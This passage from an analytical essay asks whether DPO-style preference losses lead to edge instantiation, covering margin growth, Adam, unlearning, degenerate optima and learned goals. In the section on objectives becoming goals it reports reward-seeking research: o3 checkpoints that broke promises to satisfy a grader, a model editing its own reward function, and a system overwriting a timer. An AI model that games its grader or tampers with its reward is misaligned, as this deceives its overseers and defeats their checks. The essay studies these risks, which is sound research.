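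This theory applies to DPO wherever the loss reduces to logistic regression on feature differences, as it does when developers train only a model's last layer. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a non-uniform reference model only adds an offset for each pair. Sasaki and Sato apply the 2017 theorem to their linear approximation of a full network and conclude that the weight change approaches the maximum-margin direction.

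They also looked for signs of this in real models by adding up the training pressure on each of 1,000 pairs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 10% of pairs with the largest totals accounted for 12% of the pressure after one epoch and 52% after three. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 11% to 44%. In two small GPT-2 models, it took 1,000 epochs to reach 40% and 44%.

The theory predicts this concentration, but it is weak evidence that training approaches the maximum-margin direction. A pair that the model keeps ordering wrongly also keeps a large weight in the gradient, so a few such pairs would dominate even if the data weren't separable.

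### Whether late training only rescales the solution

In the linear theory, much of late training slowly scales up a nearly settled solution. This looks benign because the model's ranking of answers barely changes. The solution also looks rather conservative, whereas an edge-instantiating optimizer would be expected to find something much stranger. In Sasaki and Sato's approximation, the weights *w* represent the change from the starting model, so training approaches the direction that orders all the pairs correctly with the smallest weight change, measured by Euclidean length.

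However, the smallest change in the weights may not be the one people wanted. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer scores 1 point higher on accuracy and 3 points higher on elaborate formatting. The maximum-margin direction then gives formatting three times the weight of accuracy. If the better answer in a new pair scores 1 point higher on accuracy but 3 points lower on formatting, the model ranks the pair wrongly, with a margin of −0.8 times the training margin. As the training margin grows from 5 to 10, the new pair's margin goes from −4 to −8.

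Long training enlarges this mistake but doesn't create it, since the first step already points in the same direction. For a classifier, that mostly means misplaced confidence, but in a language model the scale of the rewards works like an inverse temperature and changes which answers the model produces.

Real datasets can contain such features. Developers sometimes take all the preferred answers from one model and all the rejected answers from another. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that any habit more common in one of the two generators then helps predict the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality. If one generator always has the habit and the other never does, the habit predicts the label perfectly. The bias can also be stronger for some kinds of prompt than on average across the dataset.

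DPO seems well suited to picking up such habits because it learns from the differences between two answers. Sasaki and Sato found that over 90% of the entries in a pair's gradient feature vector were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the words the two answers share, whose contributions cancel.

Mislabelled pairs could also have a disproportionate influence on the final direction. If a model has enough parameters to fit them, they are likely to be among the hardest pairs and therefore among the support vectors.

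### Adam changes the speed and the direction

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If every gradient shrinks a thousandfold, Adam's steps return to their earlier size once the average has adjusted. This cancels the exponential shrinking of the gradient that makes the margin grow only logarithmically under plain gradient descent. In the idealized single-pair case, the margin would grow at a constant rate and reach 10 after 10 units of time instead of 22,000.

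Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove a result of this kind for linear logistic regression in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. They leave out epsilon, a small constant normally added to Adam's denominator to keep the division stable. The loss then falls exponentially with the sum of the learning rates so far, so the learning-rate schedule is the main limit on the margin. This is a problem for the opposing view, which relies on training slowing down by itself as the loss falls.

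Adam also approaches a different direction. Gradient descent maximizes the smallest margin for a given Euclidean length of the weights, whereas Adam without epsilon maximizes it for a given size of the largest single weight, so many weights can be at that size at once. In the formatting example, Adam gives accuracy and formatting equal weight. The new pair's margin is then −0.5 times the training margin, which is better than gradient descent's −0.8 but still ranks the pair in the wrong order.

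*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that, with epsilon included, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient once the gradient is small compared with epsilon, so they again shrink with it. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the step number, this happens after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε). The direction of the weights changes much later, after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, and this change can improve or worsen predictions on new data.

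The usual epsilon is 10⁻⁸. If a gradient of length 1 were spread evenly over 8 billion weights, each entry would be about 10⁻⁵, so the gradient would have to shrink roughly a thousandfold before epsilon mattered. If all pairs had equal margins, that would happen at a margin between 7 and 8. So epsilon may slow the growth of margins, but only once they are already large.

Two details of Adam preserve some of the fading before then. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, not for each pair, so an easy pair still loses influence while harder pairs supply most of the gradient. It also averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps at the common default setting. In a run of a few hundred steps, that average still includes the large early gradients, so the steps shrink as the gradients do.

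The direction is harder to predict when developers train on small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example at a time, converges to the Euclidean solution instead. In general, the direction depends on the batches and the data. Adding random batches or momentum to plain gradient descent doesn't change the final direction, according to the survey of earlier work in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026). Sasaki and Sato's theorem assumes gradient flow, so it doesn't establish which direction DPO approaches under Adam.

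### Weight decay and changing features

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which in the linear case gives the loss a finite optimum. Soudry and colleagues note that with a fixed penalty of this kind, the solution is generally no longer the maximum-margin one. Zhang, Zou and Cao cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li on AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. It shows that if training converges, the end point satisfies the optimality conditions of a problem that caps the largest weight. A cap can also change how fast training converges. Nika and colleagues limit the norm of the weights from the start and find that gradient descent on the DPO loss then converges exponentially fast.

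In fine-tuning, though, weight decay has little effect. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step shrinks the weights by one part in ten million, or about 0.1% over 10,000 steps. It also pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward the reference model.

The linear theory assumes fixed features, but a deep network can change its features during training. In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended part of the theory to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods in machine learning, cites their finding that image classifiers' margins kept growing relative to the size of the weights after the classifiers stopped making training errors. Language models aren't exactly homogeneous, and the linear approximation is reliable only near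 the starting weights. If the features keep changing, late training can do more than rescale the solution.

A language model also differs from a linear scorer because its probabilities cannot exceed 1, which caps the implicit reward of the preferred answer. If the answer has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, the cap is 6.9 at a beta of 0.1. Once the reward reaches the cap, the margin can grow only if the rejected answer becomes less likely, and that answer's log-probability has no lower limit.

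### Gradient ascent as a contrast

Research on machine unlearning shows what happens when training only pushes answers down. Unlearning aims to make a trained model forget particular data, such as private information. A common method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to lower the log-probability of the unwanted answers. Every unit of reduction counts equally, so the push on an answer doesn't weaken once the answer is very unlikely. In a single-pair model like the one above, 22,000 units of time would lower the log-probability by 22,000.

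Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaced this with the rejected half of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The gradient of this loss, known as NPO, is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(β log(π/π_ref)). The multiplier starts at 1 and, with β at 0.1, falls to about 0.013 once an answer's log-probability has dropped by 50. As β approaches 0, the multiplier stays close to 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. For logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, the paper proves that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

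Neither the gradient ascent loss nor the NPO loss has a finite optimum, but NPO was much more stable in practice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested both with Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of 200 fictitious authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero under gradient ascent, and it produced gibberish. NPO with an added term that preserved the remaining data was the only method that meaningfully forgot 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's usefulness. This supports the opposing view, because the lack of an optimum did not by itself cause a rapid collapse.

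These experiments used AdamW, which might have been expected to cancel the fading, but the runs were short enough that Adam's long memory probably preserved much of the difference between the two methods. Forgetting 10% of the authors involves 400 question-answer pairs, or about 125 steps over 10 epochs with 32 pairs per batch.

Later work agrees that the shrinking weight helps but also reports drawbacks. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO forgets less strongly than gradient ascent but does less damage to the rest of the model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) credits the weight with limiting excessive negative updates. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) reports that measuring progress against the reference model makes NPO spread its updates unevenly across answers, because how far an answer has moved from that model is a poor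 measure of how much forgetting it still needs.

*IMU* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports an experiment in which NPO quickly cut accuracy on the data to be forgotten to about 2.4% and held it there, but accuracy on the data to be retained kept falling, from 92.0% to 85.9%. Shrinking updates can evidently still do harm after the model has forgotten what it was meant to, perhaps because even small updates aimed at forgotten answers change weights that other answers depend on.

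## A diverging margin compared with an unbounded preference over outcomes

The argument's fourth premise is that extremes occur because they score high on a preference over outcomes. A margin and a utility are different quantities, and a model with huge margins may not be pursuing anything. The two are easy to confuse because "unbounded" can describe both a margin that training can always widen and a preference that nothing can satisfy.

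### The scale of a utility and the scale of a reward

The standard theory of expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that an agent with sufficiently consistent choices between gambles acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. The choices determine that function only up to a positive linear rescaling, so multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any choice.

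Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 3 to three outcomes. A coin flip between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 1.5, so the agent prefers it to a guarantee of the middle outcome. If all the utilities are ten times as large, the agent compares 15 with 10 and still takes the coin flip.

The size of a utility difference between two outcomes therefore has meaning only in comparison with a difference involving a third outcome. A utility function is unbounded in a meaningful sense if, for any multiple of the gap between two given outcomes, some other outcome is better by at least that much. An agent with such a function would give up a guaranteed good outcome for a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one. Rescaling the function does not change whether it has this property.

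Adding a constant to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged, but multiplying every reward by a constant does not. If a reward difference of 1 becomes a difference of 10, the predicted chance of winning goes from 73% to 99.995%. The scale of the rewards therefore represents how reliably judges will choose one answer over the other, and an infinite margin means they are predicted to choose the same answer every time. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) presents a method for reinforcement learning from preferences that penalizes large values specifically to keep the rewards from becoming unbounded. By contrast, shrinking all of a pure maximizer's utilities by a common factor would not change its choices.

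In the linear theory, late training mostly multiplies the margins by a common factor. This would not change the choice of an agent that simply picked the answer with the highest reward, which weakens the resemblance between a diverging margin and an unbounded preference over outcomes.

### Texts, outcomes and the model's own probabilities

A margin compares two texts, while a utility function ranks states of the world, including ones that nobody has described. Sending a text to a user is an action with consequences, and a judge may have considered them, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. But the judge sees only the text, and the loss has no term for what happens after someone reads it.

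Another difference is that a model trained with DPO doesn't compute its implicit reward when it answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe the policy network as representing both the language model and the reward. But calculating that reward requires the reference model, which isn't used to generate answers after training.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A with a probability of 90% and answer B with 10%, and training changes these to 80% and 20%. With beta at 1, the implicit reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, for B and −0.12 for A. An agent that maximized the implicit reward would always give answer B, even though the trained model still gives answer A 80% of the time.

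An ideal DPO policy is the exact solution of a maximization problem, but that alone does not make the model an optimizer in the sense used in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper reserves the word for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Its example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but which runs no search itself.

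Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through settings of the weights. Whether the resulting language model is also an optimizer depends on how it works inside, which we can't tell from the formula for the loss.

### What a further gain is worth

Widening a margin lowers the loss by less as the margin grows, which affects how training trades one pair against another. Reducing one pair's margin from 10 to 9 raises the loss by about 0.00008, while increasing another pair's from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.38, nearly 5,000 times as much.

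If the loss were minus the margin, the two changes would cancel out. Training could keep widening whichever margins were easiest to widen, even if that made the model get other pairs wrong. The logistic loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly or barely gets right. This weighting differs from the molecular smiley faces example, where a single count grows at the expense of everything else.

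However, diminishing returns only restrain an optimizer whose effort depends on the size of the gain. Plain gradient descent is restrained because its steps shrink with the gradient, although Adam can partly undo this. An agent that compares finished plans and picks the best one isn't restrained, because it still prefers a gain of 0.00001 to no gain. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to doubt that preference training behaves like an ideal maximizer, but they wouldn't make an ideal maximizer safe.

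### Reward scale as an inverse temperature

Rescaling the rewards does not change what a pure maximizer chooses. But language models usually sample their answers, and the scale of the rewards strongly affects a sampler because the formula for the optimal policy contains the factor exp(r/β).

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes that policy as a Gibbs-form solution, after the distribution that physicists use for a system at a fixed temperature. Beta acts as the temperature. A hot system spreads over many states, and a cold one settles into the state with the lowest energy, which corresponds here to the answer with the highest reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten, so the scale of the rewards works as an inverse temperature. (The literature is inconsistent about the symbol: in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), β is itself the inverse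 temperature, the reciprocal of beta as used here.)

Take three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, a uniform reference model and a beta of 1. The policy gives them these probabilities:

| Rewards multiplied by | Answer with reward 1 | Answer with reward 0.9 | Answer with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁴³ |

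The ranking is the same in every row, so a pure maximizer would choose the first answer each time. The sampler initially gives the first two answers almost equally often, but it ends up almost never giving the second, even though the second is nearly as good. Larger rewards thus make the sampler behave almost like a maximizer. This is probably the best mathematical point in favour of the resemblance, because it answers the objection from rescaling. Multiplying every reward by the same factor makes no difference only if the agent already maximizes.

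The effect is more worrying when the answer with the highest reward is rare and strange. Suppose that ordinary answers all have a reward of 0, and that a bizarre answer has a reward of 5 and a probability of one in a million under the reference model. With beta at 1, the policy gives the bizarre answer about 0.015% of the time. If the rewards double, this rises to 2%, and if they triple, to 77%. As rewards grow, the exponential term eventually outweighs any fixed reference probability, so the protection the reference model provides can disappear quickly.

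A small beta magnifies a slim majority even when the optimal margin is finite, as it is when judges disagree. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also derives the optimum for this case. If 60% of judges prefer an answer, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained model would produce the preferred one over the other 98% of the time, even though only 60% of judges preferred it.

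With a bounded-margin loss, the developer chooses the temperature. When only a model's last layer is trained, IPO becomes ordinary linear regression, and Ramesh and colleagues give a formula for the solution that is proportional to 1/(2β). Training longer brings the weights closer to that solution, whose scale is fixed. With the logistic loss on separable data, the scale keeps growing, so training longer acts like slowly lowering the temperature.

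The temperature determines how strongly a policy concentrates on the highest-reward answer, but whether that answer is strange depends on the reward. If the highest-reward answer is also the best answer, lowering the temperature improves the policy.

### The cauldron with a capped utility

The closest counterpart to the logistic loss is the cauldron agent with a capped utility, which floods the workplace to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the modeled probability that the preferred answer wins, so training also pushes that probability from 0.999 towards 0.9999.

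The change raises the agent's expected utility by 0.0009 and lowers the model's loss by almost exactly the same amount, from 0.0010 to 0.0001. The amounts match because −log p is nearly equal to 1 − p when the probability p is close to 1.

The side effects can also be out of proportion to the gain. Raising the preference probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the margin by 2.3. With beta at 0.1, the log-ratio margin rises by 23, which multiplies the odds of producing the preferred answer over the rejected one by ten billion. Each further nine multiplies the odds by ten billion again, for a tenth of the previous gain. An agent that weighed the size of the change in its behaviour against the benefit would have stopped much earlier.

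The two probabilities refer to different things, however. The agent raises the probability of an event in the world, which it can do only by acting on the world. The preference loss concerns a verdict that a judge has already given, and raising the modeled probability of that verdict makes the model more confident in predicting it.

A forecaster can also be too confident. If the judges agree only 99.9% of the time and the data reflect this, moving the prediction to 99.99% raises the average loss. For the cauldron agent, a higher probability is always better. If each pair has only one label and the model is large enough to fit every label, the loss no longer corrects overconfidence, and the two cases look more alike again.

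In DPO, the policy that generates text also predicts which response is preferred. A separate reward model can become more confident in its predictions without changing the text a policy produces, but a model trained with DPO can become more confident only by changing how likely it is to produce certain texts. The comparison with the capped cauldron is therefore accurate in that an optimizer makes large changes to raise a probability slightly. But this doesn't imply that the model prefers flooded rooms or their equivalent in text.

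Under gradient flow, moving a single pair from 0.999 to 0.9999 takes about nine times as long as all the training before it. The agent would choose the plan with the higher probability of success.

### Two kinds of edge

The "edge" in edge instantiation is an edge of the space of outcomes, such as a universe full of tiny faces. In theorems about preference losses, the word often means an edge of the space of probability distributions, where at least one answer has probability 0. The two are less closely related than the shared word suggests.

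Many edges of the second kind are harmless. A model that never answers "54" to "What is 7 times 8?" is on such an edge, and so is a pocket calculator. A language model that always chooses its most probable next word is at a corner of the space, because each prompt then has exactly one possible answer, but that answer can be dull without being bizarre.

A proof in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) contains a harmful case in which the reference model gives two answers a probability of one half each and never produces a third, and the dataset compares only the first two. IPO's loss then fixes only the ratio between the first two probabilities. At a beta of 0.1, the target ratio is 148 to 1, so the loss is at its minimum if the first answer has a probability of 0.148, the second 0.001 and the third 0.851, although the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. The first two answers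 could become arbitrarily rare at the same ratio, with the third taking nearly all the probability, and the loss would still be at its minimum.

If the third answer is dangerous or meaningless, this is a serious failure. But it occurs under a bounded-margin loss, so an infinite margin can't be the cause. The loss is equally low when the third answer keeps a probability of 0, so the bad solution and a good one are both optimal, whereas the molecular smiley faces score higher than the outcome people wanted. Jiang and colleagues say that datasets almost never contain enough constraints to make IPO's optimum unique, so such ties should be common.

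An extreme outcome doesn't require an extreme distribution either. A model that spread its probability evenly over a thousand wordings of the same dangerous instruction would have a varied distribution and a terrible effect. In a LessWrong discussion of reward hacking, one commenter recalled a system that had to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned 0. The account is second-hand, but it resembles edge instantiation much more closely than a missing answer does. The measured time reached its lowest possible value in a way nobody wanted, and the objective was bounded, since a running time can't fall below 0.

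### Whether a training objective becomes a goal

The fourth premise holds in full only if a trained model has something like a preference of its own. Alignment researcher Alex Turner made an influential case against assuming this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward changes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, the robot gets better at recognizing trash and more inclined to pick it up, but it doesn't necessarily come to care about the reward.

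Turner concludes that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because a utility function expresses how good outcomes are, while a reward is an instruction for updating the network. His essay is about reinforcement learning methods that adjust a policy directly without planning, but he adds that a similar lesson applies to loss signals. In *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, he distinguishes the loss as a computation that modifies the network from the loss as something an agent might care about keeping low.

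It is hard to make sense of a model caring about the margin of a preference loss, because training computes the margin on a fixed set of texts and nothing the finished model writes to a user can widen it. A model could more plausibly come to care about something that accompanied preferred answers, such as readers' approval.

People who think objectives do become goals often argue that training selects weights that score well, so it should produce models that try to score well. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about it. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might go to the doors or to other red objects. The example shows that a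 model can end up with a goal other than the training objective.

Beren Millidge reaches a related conclusion in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it searches possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to good responses, so nearly all the optimization happens during training. The chess program needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas a network that plays from a learned mapping needs to train on millions of games.

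Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to fail differently. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can reach behaviour arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, while an amortized one depends on how well its learned mapping generalizes. The thought experiments behind edge instantiation assume a very powerful direct optimizer. A network trained with DPO is, at least by default, an amortized optimizer in Millidge's sense, so its strange answers are more likely to be generalization errors than solutions found by search.

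### A goal that the model pursues by search

This default has exceptions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training could produce a network that runs its own search, if searching works well on the training task. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective would be whatever happened to work in training. They worry that it might take "extremal actions" well outside its intended behaviour, which would be edge instantiation in the full sense.

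Millidge accepted the possibility but thought the architecture of networks at the time made it difficult, since a single pass through the network has a fixed length and search usually needs many repeated steps. He also noted that a model can carry information between passes in the text it writes, and he described step-by-step prompting as a basic form of planning. Models that write long chains of reasoning before answering are now common, so this obstacle is weaker than when he wrote.

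Turner has revised part of his case too. He had argued that an agent early in reinforcement learning knows nothing about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models have read about reward before this training starts, and he no longer endorses the argument. He considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

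Other people reject more of the essay. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner himself makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, but doubts that real training comes close to it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are reversed. They then gave the models a coding task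 that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the size of the increase varied between evaluations.

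This comes fairly close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the late checkpoint usually gave up finishing the task when it believed the grader preferred honesty. It doesn't meet his stricter published test, which also requires a system to try to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues add that their measure doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that training never leads a model to act on beliefs about what earns reward.

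It is unclear how far this carries over to preference losses. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores answers that the model generates, so attending to the grader can raise the score. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and the model generates none during training. A model could still pick up a habit of pleasing judges if the preferred texts showed one, but the o3 experiment didn't test this.

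There is also little reason to think that the form of the loss would determine the form of a learned goal. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wondered whether systems trained on pass-or-fail coding tasks might learn to maximize if their rewards were real numbers. The guess is reasonable, but nobody there offered evidence for it, and under DPO the model never receives a numerical reward as an input. A model could acquire an open-ended goal, such as getting as much approval from users as possible, when trained with a bounded-margin loss, and a modest goal or none when trained with the logistic loss. If a trained model did pursue extreme outcomes by search, capping the margin would not ensure that it stopped.

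## Degenerate optima that the loss permits

A prompt has an astronomical number of possible answers, and a preference pair contains only two of them. Russell's remark about unconstrained variables would apply to all the others. The mathematics shows that some policies that minimize the loss are absurd, while others with the same loss are just what developers want. This is weaker than the argument's third premise, which is that whatever the loss leaves free takes extreme values.

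### What a pair leaves free

The DPO loss depends on the two answers' probabilities only through their ratio, so multiplying both by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, as Jiang and colleagues show. Suppose the reference model gives each of the two answers a probability of 10%, and all other answers share the remaining 80%. The four policies below then have the same log-ratio margin, ln 4 (about 1.39), and the same loss.

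| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.9995 |

Both answers are more probable than they were under the reference model in the top row, and less probable in the bottom two. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that there are two probabilities to learn but only one constraint, so the solutions form a line along which both can rise or both can fall. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this "likelihood underdetermination".

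The squared and hinge losses can't tell these four policies apart either.

### Optima with nearly all the probability on unseen text

When the margin has no finite optimum, a policy can minimize the DPO loss while almost never producing the preferred answers. *Robust preference optimization through reward model distillation*, by Adam Fisch and colleagues, proves this for a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and a model with a separate parameter for every answer. In that setting, a policy minimizes the loss exactly when it gives every rejected answer a probability of 0 and every preferred answer a probability above 0. The preferred answers' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, and the remaining probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the data.

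A model with finite parameters never gives an answer a probability of exactly 0, so training can only approach these optima. But the loss can get very close to its minimum when the policy is already useless. If the reference model gives both answers in a pair the same probability and beta is 0.1, a policy that gives the preferred answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the rejected one 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has a margin of about 20.7 and a loss of about one billionth. A policy that gives the preferred answer 99% and the rejected one 0.1% has a much higher loss, 0.41. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also describes how the loss is lowest when the rejected answer has a probability near zero, whatever the probability of the preferred one.

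Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is more realistic than it looks, since real datasets often have a single label per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. They call the result overfitting, though of an unusual kind. An overfitted model normally repeats its training answers too closely, but this one might almost never produce anything like the good answers it was shown.

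They add that beta doesn't help, because it can limit how fast training reaches the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination". This is right about the set of optima, but speed may matter more in a short run. At a log-ratio margin of 8, the gradient weight is 0.31 if beta is 0.1 and 0.0003 if beta is 1.

The word "destination" also suggests that training is heading for the degenerate policies, which the theorem doesn't prove. The same set of optima includes the policy that always gives the preferred answer, and in the setting of the theorem, ordinary gradient descent on a single pair goes there. Give every answer *y* a score θ_y and let its probability be proportional to e^(θ_y). The rescaling constant cancels in the margin, which leaves

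$$m = \beta\big[(\theta_w - \theta_l) - (\theta_w^{\text{ref}} - \theta_l^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The scores of unseen answers don't appear in this formula, so training never changes them. Each step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount. If 1,000 answers to a prompt are equally probable at the start, the preferred answer has a probability of 96% when the log-ratio margin reaches 20, and each unseen answer's probability has fallen from 0.1% to 0.004%.

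In this case the unconstrained variables do not change, and the unseen answers lose probability only because the preferred answer gains it. A proof that bad optima exist is therefore not enough to support the third premise. Something must also lead training toward them, most likely the parameters that answers share.

### A bag-of-words model that collapses

Fisch and colleagues study the effect of sharing in a bag-of-words model, which has one score per token and ignores word order. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

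In a small example, there are three tokens, a, b and c, and every text is two tokens long. The preferred text is "a b" and the rejected one is "c b". All scores start at 0, so each of the nine possible texts has a probability of 1/9, or about 0.11.

The margin depends on the difference between the two texts' token counts. The preferred text has one more a and one fewer c, and b cancels because both texts contain it. Each gradient step therefore raises a's score, lowers c's by the same amount, and leaves b's unchanged. After some training the scores are (s, 0, −s) and the log-ratio margin is 2s.

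| Log-ratio margin | "a b" (preferred) | "c b" (rejected) | "a a" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.000006 | 0.96 |

The probability of the preferred text rises at first, peaking at 0.165 when the log-ratio margin is about 1.7. From a margin of 3.7 onward, the model is less likely to produce the preferred text than it was before training. With beta at 0.1, that log-ratio margin is a DPO margin of only 0.37. The loss keeps falling throughout because the rejected text becomes rare even faster.

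The paper proves two general results about this model. One is that each step either lowers an upper bound on the preferred text's probability or leaves it unchanged. In the example, the bound is e^(−s), which starts at 1 and falls to 0.02 by the last row. The probability can still rise while the bound is falling, as long as the bound is loose, as it does in the early steps.

The other result shows that the text that gains probability is the token with the largest excess in the preferred answer, repeated to the full length. The paper states this result as a steadily widening gap between two probabilities, which can't hold because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The proof uses log-probabilities, however, and the result is correct for those. In the example, the gap in log-probability is s, which is 4 at a log-ratio margin of 8, so "a a" is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as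 "a b".

Not every pair has this effect. Suppose there is a fourth token, d, and the preferred text "a b" is paired with the rejected text "c d". The scores of a and b rise together, and the probability of "a b" climbs from 0.06 toward 0.25, the maximum possible under any bag-of-words model. (As printed, the proposition about the upper bound implies that the bound strictly falls here too, but it stays at 1.) The collapse occurs only if the preferred answer contains tokens other than those that most distinguish it from the rejected one.

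When two answers share most of their words, the preferred answer can become less probable even as the margin grows, and in long texts the drop can be enormous. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, all equally probable at the start, and the two answers are 100 tokens long and differ in one token. At a log-ratio margin of 21.6, which is a DPO margin of about 2.2 when beta is 0.1, half of the tokens the model produces are the preferred answer's distinctive token, and the preferred answer as a whole is less probable by a factor of e⁵⁸. If the two answers have no tokens in common and never repeat one, the preferred answer is about 50,000 times more probable at the same log-ratio margin. Fisch and colleagues point out that stopping early must therefore be a compromise, because pairs with similar answers collapse while pairs with distinct answers are still underfitted.

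These figures come from a model that doesn't distinguish between positions in a sentence, so they aren't predictions about language models. They do show that a policy can be ruined even when its margin looks ordinary.

### Why this looks like edge instantiation

The bag-of-words case is probably the result about preference losses that comes closest to the molecular smiley faces. From one comparison the model has learned, in effect, that a's are good and c's are bad. The two-token text with the most a's and fewest c's is "a a", which nobody asked for. It has the highest implicit reward of any text, ahead of the preferred answer "a b" by beta times s, so the model ranks an exaggerated version of the preferred answer above the answer itself.

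The case also has the trade-off needed for Russell's remark to apply. Each text has room for only two tokens, so a second "a" must replace the "b", which may have been the useful part of the answer.

The resemblance weakens when we compare the collapsed policy, which nearly always writes "a a", with others that have the same margin. At a log-ratio margin of 8, its scores are (4, 0, −4). Raising the score of b to 4 gives (4, 4, −4), which doesn't change the loss because b cancels in the margin. But the probability of "a b" rises from 2% to 25%, and the resulting policy is the best available to a model of this kind.

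Gradient descent reaches the collapsed policy because the gradient for b's score is always zero, so that score never changes. This is the bias toward small weight changes that Soudry and colleagues described. The change from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, −4) has length 5.7, while the change to (4, 4, −4) has length 6.9.

The growing margin contributes because it determines how far the probabilities shift. "a a" overtakes "a b" as soon as the margin is positive, but at a log-ratio margin of 0.5 their probabilities are still only 18% and 14%. A squared loss would stop at that margin if beta were 1, but with beta at 0.1 its target is 5, which would put 84% on "a a" and 7% on "a b". A bounded margin therefore limits the damage only if the bound is low enough.

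### Unseen answers at a margin of zero

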